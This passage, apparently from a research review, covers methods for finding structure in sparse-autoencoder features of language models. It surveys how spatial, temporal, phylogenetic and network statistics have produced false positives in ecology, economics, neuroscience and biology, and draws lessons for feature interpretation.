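A possible cause is that the text itself contains groups of words that appear together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with a network far simpler than a language model. Its input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which common words appear in a chunk of Wikipedia text. The network compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to restore it. Each word i has a direction wᵢ, and the restored value for the word is

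x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where xᵢ is the original value, bᵢ is a constant and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The sum in the middle is interference, the effect of the other words in the chunk. For unrelated words, interference is noise, and training keeps it small by making their directions nearly perpendicular or by using the ReLU to cancel it. For related words it can help. If "December" is in the chunk, "Christmas" is more likely to be there too, so the network restores "Christmas" more accurately when the two directions overlap.

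When Prieto and colleagues compressed the list to 200 numbers, the directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 numbers but returned when the team added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The researchers found the same circle when they analysed the word data directly, without a neural network. Interference also helped the network restore rarer words. It could hardly restore "Beatles" from that word alone, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the test chunks that contained "Beatles".

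Clusters like those Li and colleagues found can arise in a system that only compresses word lists. The experiment shows that correlations in the data are enough to produce such clusters, but not that they cause the clusters in Gemma. The SAE may also contribute. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives links between features and their distributions from the SAE's training objective alone. Correlated concepts can also make the network's nodes, the features themselves, unreliable. On synthetic data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that SAEs clearly recovered the true features only when these did not occur together too often.

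Geometry can also arise because a task requires it. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to state the relative position of two US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair appeared more than once, so the network could not learn the map from how often cities appeared together. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). Keeping only the part of the activations that held the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that part lowered it to 22%. Unlike a match between co-firing and direction, this is evidence that the network uses the relation.

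### Separating direct links from indirect ones

In the example with four features, snow and skiing fire together only because both follow winter. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, aims to remove such indirect links. Its method first screens pairs of features by where they are active, because testing every pair in a large dictionary would be impractical. It then applies nodewise LASSO, a regression that predicts each feature from its candidate neighbours. For feature i, the regression finds the coefficients β that minimise

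(1/N) Σₜ (zₜᵢ − Σₖ βᵢₖzₜₖ)² + λ Σₖ |βᵢₖ|

where zₜᵢ is the value of feature i on text sample t, N is the number of samples, and k runs over the candidate neighbours. The last term penalises every non-zero coefficient, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them. A coefficient that remains becomes a link. Snow, for instance, would keep a link to winter but not to skiing, which adds no information once the regression includes winter. Finally, the method repeats the analysis on resampled data and calibrates the links against a null model.

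The study applied this method to GemmaScope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, using general web text and a set of texts on hazardous biology. The networks had few links, were stable under resampling and divided into modules. Many neighbourhoods contained features with related meanings. Only some of the structure appeared in both sets of text. Neither similarity between feature directions nor plain correlation between activations explained the networks well. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because broad clusters can match the directions even when individual links do not.

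The blog post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* applies a very similar method to Gemma 2 27B, but screens pairs by correlation. It reports 30 runs on random samples of web text, each repeated with every feature's values shuffled separately. Based on the shuffled data, an estimated 96% or so of the 204,609 links that appeared in at least one run were due to chance. For the 57,047 links that appeared at least twice, the estimate was 3.5%. Only 302 links appeared in all 30 runs, and they joined 227 of the SAE's roughly 131,000 features. The largest connected group held 98 features on mixed subjects. A handful of smaller groups were mostly grammatical, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be", and most of the many tiny groups apparently each consisted of duplicates of one feature.

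The shuffle in the blog post destroys all dependence between features, so it shows how many links chance would produce among unrelated ones. It does not test whether a link is direct. If the regression failed to remove the link between snow and skiing, that link would still pass the shuffle test because the two features do fire together. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* proved that nodewise LASSO recovers the right links given enough normally distributed data, but SAE features are almost always zero and so are not normally distributed. The links therefore only approximate conditional dependence.

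### Groups that change the model's answers

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about countries, translations and verbs. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose values across a prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and removed features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining features formed connected groups, including one for China and another for capital cities.

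When the researchers switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered a question about China's language with "English", Nigeria's official language. Replacing the country this way worked in 96% of cases, and replacing both the country and the type of fact worked in 90%. For verbs, the rates were 48% and 19%.

These groups affect the output, but their links may not connect different concepts. In a short prompt, any two features that fire only on the word "China" have a correlation near 1. A chain of such features through the layers may represent a single concept that the model carries forward. The interventions act on whole groups, so they do not test whether the links within a group matter.

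### The missing test of assortativity

Nearly all of this work uses modularity, clustering or small-world measures. Literature searches turn up only one recent use of assortativity in this area, in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), which studies recurrent neural networks, not SAE features. That paper uses degree assortativity, which measures whether nodes with many links tend to connect to one another and requires no information about concepts. *A Path Already Walked* lists twelve ideas from network neuroscience that could be applied to language models, and assortativity is not among them. The paper proposes checking whether communities match independently labelled functions, but reports no experiments.

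Assortativity by category would address the question directly, because researchers can choose the categories before building the network. The category labels must not come from the texts on which the features fire. Automatic descriptions usually come from those texts, so features that fire together tend to get similar descriptions, which makes the test circular. These descriptions can also be wrong. Deng and colleagues found that none of the groups for prompts about Spain had a description mentioning Spain, and that some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as about Scotland.

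Winnicki and colleagues came closer to an independent standard by using the chapters of a biology textbook. Sentences from one chapter activated features in a compact region of their network. However, they had selected the features partly by how strongly each was concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters, which makes this result more likely.

A cleaner test could start with several hundred concepts already categorized in a thesaurus. The researcher would find the feature that responds most specifically to each concept in short prompts, merge near-duplicates, and link the features according to their activity on other text. If there were ten categories with equal numbers of features and links, about 10% of links would fall within a category by chance. If 30% did, the coefficient would be (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.22.

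The researcher would also have to choose the link rule in advance, because it can change the result. In the example with four features, suppose winter and summer belong to the category "seasons", and snow and skiing to "snow". The assortativity is then 1 for the network of similar directions, −0.5 for firing together and −1 for conditional dependence. Four features are too few for a real test, but the labels are the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the link rule. The researcher would also need to compare a positive result with a network of the words themselves, linked whenever they appear in the same passage. If that network were just as assortative, the grouping of the features could reflect only which words people use together.

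## How have spatial statistics misled the fields that use them?

A high Moran's I shows that a feature has a spatial pattern, but not what the pattern represents. To find out, a researcher usually compares the feature with something else on the map, such as temperature, income or another feature. Biologists, economists and neuroscientists have made errors at this step, because unrelated patterns that vary smoothly often resemble each other by chance.

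A simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose n towns lie along a road and two variables are unrelated to each other. Adjacent towns have a correlation of ρₓ in the first variable and ρᵧ in the second, and each correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further town. The correlation between the two variables then strays from 0 about as far as it would with only

n* = n(1 − ρₓρᵧ)/(1 + ρₓρᵧ)

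independent towns. With 100 towns and both correlations at 0.9, n* is about 10. A test that treats the towns as independent calls any correlation beyond about ±0.2 significant, but with ten independent towns, chance produces one that large roughly half the time.

Adding towns along the same road produces more false positives. With 200 towns, the correlation between adjacent towns is about 0.95 and n* is still about 10, but the threshold for significance falls to ±0.14, so the false-positive rate rises to around 65%. If either variable has no spatial pattern, ρₓρᵧ is 0, n* equals n, and the ordinary test works.

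### Shuffled distance tables

Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, measured this failure for the Mantel test, which correlates two tables of distances. They simulated pairs of unrelated variables at 50 or 200 sites on a map one unit wide. Within each variable, the correlation between two sites fell with distance as exp(−distance/κ), so a larger κ means that sites farther apart are still correlated. They ran the test with 10,000 shuffles on each of 200 datasets per setting. At the usual 5% threshold, the test was accurate when κ was 0, meaning no spatial pattern. At κ = 0.7, the false-positive rate was 25–40% with 50 sites and up to 55% with 200.

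Shuffling one variable is meant to break its link to the other, but it also destroys the shuffled variable's spatial smoothness, so the real correlation looks extreme by comparison. A small p-value may then mean only that both variables have a spatial pattern, which the researcher already knew.

Guillot and Rousset found that the partial Mantel test, which many biologists thought solved this problem, did hardly any better. The test adds a third table, of geographical distances, and correlates what is left of the first two after a linear regression on the third. A smooth random pattern has high and low patches all over the map, and a linear regression on distance removes little of that structure. The partial test worked only when the spatial structure was a steady trend across the map.

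These simulated patterns were very smooth, so Guillot and Rousset also tried a realistic case. They took the 196 sites and their elevations from a study of a parasitic worm in Cameroon, and simulated infection levels that were as smooth as the real ones but unrelated to elevation. The partial Mantel test found an effect of elevation in 27.5% of 200 runs.

Legendre and Fortin defended the Mantel tests in 2010, writing that they had correct error rates, but Guillot and Rousset argued that the simulations behind this claim had either no spatial pattern or one much finer than the map. A second defence relied on average correlations, which could not show whether the tests were reliable. In the setting where the partial test did worst, the average was only 0.005, and the false positives came from the spread around it. Legendre, Fortin and Borcard later wrote in *Should the Mantel test be used in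 spatial analysis?* (2015) that it was incorrect to use the test either to detect spatial patterns or to control for them.

The shuffle is fair for detecting a pattern in one variable, but the test often misses real patterns. In simulations of Dutch dialects, *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* found that the test almost never detected gradients running in certain directions across the country.

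UW Pressbooks' *Mantel test* explains that the test is still useful when the hypothesis is about distances. Some quantities exist only for pairs, such as the easiest route between two animal populations (Quilodrán et al., 2023, *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*). Crabot et al. (2019) proposed a corrected version of the test whose null model keeps the spatial pattern.

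Representational similarity analysis has the same weakness because it also correlates two tables of differences. For example, a researcher might compare the differences between towns' activations with the differences between their average incomes. Nearby towns tend to be similar in both, so a test that shuffles the towns will produce too many significant results. Regressing out geographical distance, as the partial Mantel test does, will not fix this.

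### Random maps that explain history

Economists ran into the problem in ordinary regressions. "Persistence" studies explain a present outcome, such as attitudes towards immigrants, by events in the same places long ago. They often report very large t statistics. A t statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about ±2 usually counts as significant.

*The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) examines 27 such studies from leading journals. It illustrates the suspicion with two randomly generated smooth maps, one standing for a modern outcome, such as GDP per capita, and the other for a historical variable, such as deaths in the Thirty Years' War. Regressing one map's values on the other's at a set of towns can give a highly significant result.

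Kelly then replaced variables in the published regressions with spatial noise, meaning randomly generated smooth maps. When noise replaced the historical variable, the regression commonly fitted the data better. When noise replaced the modern outcome, the historical variable could still explain it at high levels of significance. The second result is more damaging, because no historical event can have caused random numbers generated on a computer. Researchers could identify the studies most at risk in advance by computing Moran's I for the residuals, the part of the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained. If neighbouring residuals are similar, the observations are not independent and the standard errors are probably too small.

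In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for broad spatial trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant. A third paper, *Persistence, randomization, and spatial noise*, compared the historical variables in 20 studies with noise that had the same estimated spatial structure. Few of the variables did substantially better than the noise. Conley and Kelly (2025) have since turned the two replacements into formal tests.

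History may still have had an effect in these cases. An event that affected whole regions would leave a smooth pattern, and if the data contain only a few independent regions, no test can reliably tell a real influence from noise. Controlling for spatial trends may also remove part of a real effect. Kelly's criticism is about the strength of the evidence, and the 2019 paper recommends only "some caution" towards studies that report neither Moran statistics nor noise simulations.

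In such a regression, the southern-Italy feature that De Sabbata and colleagues found would correlate with unemployment across 9,959 Italian places, with a very large t statistic. But if the same feature also appeared to explain many random smooth maps of Italy, that correlation would be no reason to call it an unemployment feature.

### Neurons that drift

The closest parallel to a claim about model features comes from recordings of single neurons, where the dependence is over time instead of space. Many neuroscientists believe that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode action values. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the chance of reward for each stays fixed for a block of trials before changing. Researchers estimate the values from the animal's choices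 with a simple learning rule. After each choice, the value Q of the chosen action becomes

Q + α(R − Q)

where R is 1 if the animal got a reward and 0 if it did not, and α is the speed of learning. The researchers then regress the neuron's activity in each trial on the two values. If the relation is significant for exactly one of them, they call it an action-value neuron.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this method to 20,000 simulated neurons unrelated to the task. Their firing rates started at 2.5 spikes per second and changed by a small random step after every trial. With two tests at the 5% level, about 9.5% of unrelated neurons should pass by chance (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), but 42% did. Both the firing rate and the estimated values change slowly, so they often rise or fall together for long stretches. The team also simulated neurons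 that did follow one action value, and the method identified 42% of those as well. Passing the test was therefore no evidence that a neuron encoded value rather than simply drifting this way.

Real neurons might drift less than these simulated ones, so Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein took recordings from two unrelated experiments and paired them with the values from their simulated task. The method classified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons, and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Published studies of the striatum had reported between 12% and 40%, depending on the threshold. Doubling the number of blocks did not help, for the same reason that adding towns along the road did not.

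Their remedy was to compare each neuron with the values from other sessions, which it cannot have encoded. A neuron passes only if it follows the values of its own session more closely than it follows nearly all the others. Drifting neurons passed this test only as often as expected by chance, while 29% of the true action-value neurons passed. In earlier recordings from rats, the test reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%.

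A second problem would remain even without drift. Some neurons may encode the probability of choosing an action, which depends on the difference between the two values. Such a neuron is correlated with both values, but in noisy data often only one of the correlations is significant. The standard method treated a non-significant correlation as no correlation, so it classified 38% of simulated neurons of this kind as action-value neurons.

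Shin, Jang and colleagues, whose methods the paper had criticised, replied by reanalysing their own recordings in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021). They simulated neurons that were unrelated to action value but drifted as much as their real ones. The ordinary test detected action-value signals in just over 10% of these, when about 5% would be expected. This confirmed the bias, though it was far smaller than in the earlier simulations. They then used four stricter methods that compared the real data with artificial or exchanged data. All four had correct error rates in the simulations. Three still detected significant numbers of action-value neurons in every rat brain area tested except one part of the striatum. The fourth, which compared the data with other sessions, detected fewer, but still more than chance in several areas.

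Shin and colleagues also argued that comparing a neuron with values from other sessions can be too strict a test. In their experiments, the better option switched sides with every block, and the blocks were of similar length. The values in different sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or in opposite directions, so a true action-value neuron would also correlate with values from the wrong sessions. The ordinary test clearly finds too many action-value neurons, but the better-controlled analyses do not support the conclusion that there are none.

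A model feature can drift in the same way over a long text, because a passage on one subject, such as a war, may continue for many paragraphs. If a researcher regresses a feature's value at each word on the mood of the story, and both change slowly, the feature will often appear related to the mood even when it isn't. The researcher can easily adapt the comparison with other sessions by checking whether the feature follows the mood of its own text better than the moods of other texts. This is harder for a map of Italy, because there is only one real map, so the researcher has to generate artificial maps that are equally smooth.

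The second problem also applies to AI features. Suppose a feature's values rise steadily towards the south-east. The feature is related to both latitude and longitude, but in noisy data only latitude may reach significance, and a researcher may then call it a latitude feature. Significance for one relation and not the other doesn't justify that label, which requires a direct comparison of the two.

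### The wrong kind of smoothness

A test can allow for spatial dependence and still fail if it assumes the wrong form. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures activity in thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. To find regions that respond to a task, researchers often mark every voxel above a threshold and ask whether any cluster of marked neighbours is larger than expected by chance. The answer depends on how smooth the noise is, because smoother noise forms larger clusters.

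The standard software assumed that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested these methods on real scans, first in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015) and then on a larger scale in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took scans of healthy people at rest, analysed them as if the people had been performing a task, and repeatedly compared two randomly drawn groups. There was no true difference between the groups, so every significant cluster was a false positive.

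A sound method would produce at least one false cluster in 5% of the analyses. In the first study, the rate reached 60% with a lenient voxel threshold of p = 0.01. It was much lower with p = 0.001, though often still above 5%. Using a common rule of thumb, to accept any cluster of ten voxels at p = 0.001, produced a false cluster in 50 to 90% of analyses with most of the software. Tests of single voxels were valid and often too cautious.

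The main cause was that the real correlation curve had a much longer tail than the bell-shaped curve Eklund and colleagues drew for comparison. On the bell-shaped curve, the correlation falls from 0.14 at 10 millimetres to 0.0003 at 20. Because of the longer tail, noise could form larger clusters than the software allowed for. This matters most at a low threshold, where clusters are large and depend on correlations over longer distances.

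Permutation tests, which do not assume a particular curve, had the right error rate for comparisons of two groups. They were less reliable for testing whether a single group showed any activity. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), the same team traced this largely to artefacts such as signals from large veins. Everyone has these veins in roughly the same place, so the artefacts cancel in a comparison of two groups but add up within one. Cleaning the data and testing for both increases and decreases brought the error rates down to about 5%, though the team had to retrain the cleaning software for one dataset.

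The 2016 paper also overstated its reach by implying that the problem affected all 40,000 fMRI studies in the literature. Nichols published a rough recount on the NISOx blog, in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). He multiplied the 40,000 by the shares of papers that had original data (80%), corrected for multiple tests (59%), used clusters (79%) and used the lenient threshold (24%). This gave about 3,600 affected papers, which he rounded to 3,500. The journal at first declined to print a correction because only the interpretation of the facts was in question, but later agreed. By 2018, the team estimated that the problem affected about 2,500 of 23,000 studies. Nichols also estimated that about 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests, which he had not expected.

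Critics also disputed how serious the problem was. Flandin and Friston, in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping using random field theory*, replied that the method fails only at a low threshold, and that this failure was well known and consistent with the theory. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuromaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016) reanalysed the task studies that Eklund and colleagues had used. Most of the clusters originally reported as significant remained significant under a standard that limits the expected share of false findings instead of the chance of any false finding. These replies support stricter thresholds, but they do not validate results that were only just significant at the low one.

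A cluster on a map of feature values raises the same question. To judge whether a region the size of southern Italy could stand out by chance, a researcher needs to know how similar an unrelated feature's values are at places hundreds of kilometres apart. A curve fitted to neighbouring towns may misestimate that similarity. The veins also show a limit of permutation tests, which rule out chance but not a real signal of no interest, such as a region name repeated in every prompt.

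### Gene categories that fit any map

Neuroscientists often try to use genes to explain a map of the brain, such as a map of the density of one type of cell. Brain atlases record how active thousands of genes are in each area, and researchers correlate each gene's map with the one they want to explain. They then average the correlations within categories of genes, such as those involved in learning, and compare each average with that of randomly chosen genes.

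Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, applied gene-category enrichment analysis to 10,000 maps of random numbers. When they also randomised the gene data, a typical category was significant for 0.002% of the maps, and no category was significant for more than 0.03%. With the real gene data, categories were significant for an average of 1.5% of the maps in mice and 1.0% in humans, and the highest rates for any category were 23% in mice and 25% in humans. When the random maps were also smooth, the averages rose to 2.8% in mice and 2.2% in humans, and the highest rates to 37% and 36%.

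Most of the error came from genes that work together and so have similar maps. If one of them correlates with a random map by chance, the others do too. For k genes with an average correlation of r between them, the variance of their average score is

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

times that of a single gene. With 100 genes and r = 0.3, this is 0.31, compared with 0.01 for 100 unrelated genes. The typical chance score of the category is therefore about five and a half times as large as the random genes suggest. Smooth maps add to the error for categories whose genes vary on a similar spatial scale.

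The false results are easy to believe because the genes with the most similar maps tend to be involved in brain function. In mice, the category for regulating connections between neurons was significant for 23% of the random maps, and the category for learning for 20%. Fulcher and colleagues surveyed 76 published analyses and found that categories with higher false-positive rates were reported more often. This suggests that the bias has affected the literature, though it does not prove that any particular result is wrong.

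One repair keeps the genes as they are and replaces the brain map with random ones. Of 14 analyses of real brain maps, nine had significant categories under the usual method, one when compared with random maps, and none when compared with smooth random maps. For one cell type, the p-value for "aerobic respiration" rose from 0.0000005 under the usual method to 0.01 with random maps and 0.06 with smooth ones. The new comparison is sometimes less strict. For the density of inhibitory neurons, random maps gave 149 significant categories, while the usual method gave eight. That density follows a gradient shared by many genes, so even random sets of genes matched it well. Other researchers have adopted the smooth version, for example in *Grey matter atrophy signatures and their genetic associations*, a study of Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis.

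Groups of SAE features could mislead in the same way. Suppose a researcher reports that features labelled "weather" correlate more strongly with latitude than randomly chosen features do. Weather features tend to fire on the same inputs, so dozens of them behave like a few independent features. The fair comparison is between the group's correlation with latitude and the same group's correlation with random smooth maps.

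### Searching for the right neighbours

Even a test of whether a single feature varies by place can give too many false positives if the researcher adjusts it to the data. To use Moran's I, a researcher must decide which places count as neighbours, and some dialect researchers had tried a range of distance cut-offs and kept the most significant result. *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* tested this practice on 1,000 artificial datasets, modelled on Dutch tweets, in which language did not vary by place. With the cut-off fixed at the median distance between places, the false-positive rate was close to the intended 5%. Choosing the most significant cut-off raised it to as much as 11.7% for yes-or-no data and 14.3% for frequencies. Three independent tests at the 5% level would also give a rate of 14.3% (1 − 0.95³). The search covered more than three cut-offs, but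 their results were correlated because they used many of the same pairs of places.

The temptation to search for a cut-off is understandable, since no single one suits every pattern. In simulations where word frequency did vary by place, large cut-offs worked best for words whose frequency changed steadily across the country, and small ones for words concentrated around particular cities. The median distance between places worked reasonably well for both. But among Italian towns it would be several hundred kilometres, which is too large for a feature that is active only around Naples. A researcher who expects such features should choose a smaller cut-off before looking at any of them.

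A poor choice can also hide a strong pattern, however much data there is. The alternative in the dialect study, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, uses one table of how similar the values are and another of how close the places are. It subtracts the row and column averages from each table, then sums the products of matching entries. With suitable measures of similarity and enough data, it can detect any kind of dependence between value and location. In the simulations, it detected gradients equally well in every direction. But its p-value also comes from shuffling the values, so it would fail in the same way as the Mantel test if used to compare a feature with temperature.

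## How have tree and network statistics misled the fields that use them?

Relatives on an evolutionary tree and friends in a network resemble each other, as neighbouring towns do, so tests that assume independent data fail for them too. Biologists and sociologists have also drawn wrong conclusions from correct statistics, because phylogenetic signal, modularity or a correlation between friends can describe a pattern without showing what caused it.

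### One value of K, several histories

Blomberg's K measures how closely a trait follows a family tree. Some biologists took a low K as a sign of fast evolution, or a high K as a sign that the trait's evolution had been constrained. Revell, Harmon and Collar tested these interpretations in *Phylogenetic signal, evolutionary process, and rate* (2008). They simulated populations evolving along randomly generated trees, under processes that included pure drift, selection towards a fixed optimum and selection towards a moving one. Under drift at a constant rate, K had no relation to the rate of evolution. Under the other processes the relation was complicated, and quite different processes could produce the same K. Revell and his colleagues advised against inferring either the process or the rate from K.

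The result for drift follows from the formula. Doubling the size of every change quadruples both the spread around the root value and the spread that remains after allowing for shared history, so their ratio stays the same.

The four-species tree, with two pairs of sisters that share half their history, shows how different processes can give the same K. Under plain drift, the values of sister species have a correlation of 0.5. Any of these changes lowers it to 0.25:

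- drift becomes three times as fast (in variance) after the sisters split;
- selection pulls the trait towards an optimum, strongly enough to remove two-thirds of any deviation over the length of the tree;
- each species also gets random noise of its own, with the same variance as the drift.

If the changes are normally distributed, K has exactly the same distribution in all three cases, so no value of K is evidence for one history over the others. Blomberg and colleagues had themselves used "phylogenetic signal" only for the pattern, and thought that processes such as evolutionary constraint were difficult or impossible to estimate from comparisons between species alone.

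A language-model feature with a K of 0.4 across species names could reflect ancestry, similar appearance or similar spelling.

### A single event counted many times

Biologists often test whether two yes-or-no traits evolve together. The standard method, which Pagel introduced in 1994, compares two models. In the independent model, each trait appears and disappears at its own rates. In the correlated model, those rates depend on whether the species has the other trait. Maddison and FitzJohn (2015) showed that this test almost always favours the correlated model when the whole pattern goes back to a single event.

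*Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters* (Boyko and Beaulieu, 2023) repeated the demonstration with 100 simulated datasets for each of two scenarios. Each tree had 100 living species, of which 40 to 60 formed one complete branch. In "Darwin's scenario", every species on that branch had both traits and no other species had either, as with milk and middle ear bones in mammals. In the "unreplicated burst", every species on the branch had one trait, while the other came and went repeatedly, but only on that branch. The correlated model received an average of 92.5% of the statistical support in Darwin's scenario and 99.96% in the burst, and the independent model never had the most support in any dataset.

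Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, worked out why. Let T be the total length of all the branches and t the length of the branch on which both traits appeared. If each trait arises only once, the probability that both arise on that branch is (t/T)² if they are independent, and t/T if they always change together. The test statistic is therefore

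D = 2 ln(T/t).

If the branch makes up 1% of the tree, D is 9.2, close to the usual threshold of about 9.5 for Pagel's test. Adding species that lack both traits until the tree is twice as long raises D to 10.6. The apparent evidence grows with the number of species, although there is still only one event.

Uyeda and colleagues consider the test's result somewhat reasonable, because two traits chosen at random would rarely change on the same small branch and nowhere else. But biologists seldom choose traits at random. They look for traits that distinguish known groups, and milk and middle ear bones are both famous because they distinguish mammals.

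Felsenstein's contrasts, which compare differences between relatives instead of the species themselves, do not solve this problem. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two unrelated traits and added a sudden jump to both on the branch leading to one of two large groups. The share of significant results rose steeply with the size of the jump. For example, 40 species give 39 contrasts. Suppose the contrast between the two groups is 10 in both traits, and the other 38 contrasts are uncorrelated between the traits, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The correlation is then about 100/(100 + 38), or 0.72, while 0.31 would be enough for significance.

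In 2009, Scales and colleagues compared explanations for the share of fast muscle fibres in 22 lizard species, and the way a lizard escapes predators fitted clearly best. Four of the species were horned lizards, which differ from the others in many ways. Uyeda and colleagues refitted the data with a model that also allowed unexplained shifts anywhere on the tree. They found one strongly supported shift, on the branch leading to the horned lizards. Escape behaviour still explained part of the pattern, so the original conclusion held, but with less support.

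Boyko and Beaulieu attribute the problem to a poor choice of models rather than a failure to count events. The independent model requires each trait to change at the same rates throughout the tree, but in these scenarios all the changes occur in one part of it. The correlated model fits better partly because it allows more than one rate. They therefore added an independent model in which an unobserved "hidden state" switches both traits between two sets of rates.

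They tested the independent model with hidden states on versions of Darwin's scenario that also contained a few species with only one of the traits. Depending on where these species were on the tree, the correlated model had 11 to 78 times as much support as the simple independent model, but only 0.2 to 3.2 times as much as the hidden-state model. They treat a ratio above 2.7 as substantial. But in the original scenario, the correlated model still had clearly more support than the hidden-state model, and only a simplified hidden-state model designed for this case reversed the result. The data contain no information about whether one trait influenced the other, so the outcome depends on which models the researcher includes.

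A feature that is active for all mammals and nothing else will be associated with milk, fur and ear bones, whether the researcher tests 100 species or 5,000. Traits that evolved several times allow a better test. A feature for flight, for example, should be active for bats, birds and flying insects.

### Traits that seem to multiply species

Some groups contain far more species than others, and biologists want to know whether particular traits are responsible. A widely used method, BiSSE, fits a model with separate speciation and extinction rates for lineages with and without a trait. Biologists then compare this model with one in which the rates are the same across the whole tree.

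In *Model inadequacy and mistaken inferences of trait-dependent speciation*, Rabosky and Goldberg (2015) simulated traits that had no effect on speciation and found that BiSSE often reported a significant effect. This error was common when speciation had sped up in part of the tree for an unrelated reason, and even more common on many real evolutionary trees. Single events explain some of these errors, but others occurred for traits with no phylogenetic signal.

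Much of the problem came from comparing trait-based models with a model that has only one speciation rate. On real trees, speciation is faster in some parts than in others, so a single-rate model fits badly. A model with two rates can then fit better even if the trait that separates them has no effect on speciation. Beaulieu and O'Meara (2016) proposed a fairer comparison, in which speciation rates vary with a hidden state instead of the trait under study. The trait then has to explain the variation better than an unknown cause does. Uyeda and colleagues recommend the same principle for comparative biology in general.

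SAE features can form family trees too, because a larger SAE often splits one feature of a smaller SAE into several narrower ones. A researcher might ask whether features for concrete objects split more often than features for abstract ideas. Rejecting a model in which all features split at the same rate would not answer that question, because the rate could depend on something else, such as how often a concept occurs in the training text.

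### Picking the most structured direction first

Biologists with dozens of measurements per species often reduce them with principal component analysis and then study the first few components as if they were ordinary traits. Simulations published in 2015 showed that this creates false evolutionary patterns. When all the traits drifted at a constant rate, the first components appeared to have evolved in an "early burst", quickly at first and then more slowly.

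Suppose a biologist measures a very large number of unrelated traits for the four species on the tree, all drifting at the same constant rate. The two pairs of sisters have been separate for longer than the sisters within each pair, so the direction with the most variance is almost exactly the difference between the pairs. Sisters have nearly identical values on this first component, as if evolution had stopped when the sisters split. Its K approaches 1.8, the highest value possible on this tree. The K of the remaining components approaches 0.6, the lowest possible, as if those traits were unrelated to ancestry. Every trait evolved in the same way, so both extremes come from how the analysis sorts the variation.

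*Size-Correction and Principal Components for Interspecific Comparative Studies* (Revell, 2009) had already described a version of principal component analysis that accounts for the relatedness of species. In the later simulations, this version worked when traits evolved as it assumes, but otherwise produced similar distortions. The first few components are a biased sample of the variation, and the risk is greatest when the variation is spread over many dimensions.

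A researcher who ranks thousands of features by K or Moran's I and interprets only the top ten also has a biased sample. Those ten features show strong patterns partly because they were selected for high scores, and they provide little evidence about how the rest of the layer is organised.

### Communities in networks without groups

A high modularity does not show that a network has real groups. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from fluctuations in random graphs and complex networks*, showed that the best division of a purely random network can also score highly. For n nodes with an average of z links each, they estimated its modularity as

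Q ≈ (1 − 2/√n)(2/z)^(2/3).

For a random network with 1,000 nodes and six links per node, the estimated modularity is about 0.45, within the range typical of networks with strong communities. In any random network, some sets of nodes happen to have more links among themselves than expected, and the algorithm finds them by searching through an enormous number of divisions. This is easier when there are fewer links, so with four links per node the estimate rises to 0.59. A researcher who makes a feature network sparser by raising the threshold for a link may therefore raise its modularity without revealing any new structure.

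Networks in which links depend on distance can have even higher modularity (Q). Suppose 100 towns lie along a ring road, each linked to the next, and an algorithm divides the ring into ten stretches of ten towns. Then 90% of the links are inside a stretch, compared with 10% expected by chance, so Q is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Yet the ring has no natural boundaries, and moving every border three towns along would give the same Q.

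*The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues, 2018) illustrated the problem with six artificial networks that had equal numbers of nodes and links. The network built from eight modules had the highest modularity. A regular lattice and a network in which nodes were linked only because they were close together came next, ahead of the networks that really had two or four modules.

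This matters for the brain because most of its connections are short. Betzel and colleagues replaced the usual expected number of links with the number predicted from the distance between brain regions. The algorithm then found different modules, whose members were spread across the brain and joined by long connections.

A network that links SAE features with similar directions is also based on distance. Such a network is likely to have high modularity even if the features vary smoothly and have no natural groups.

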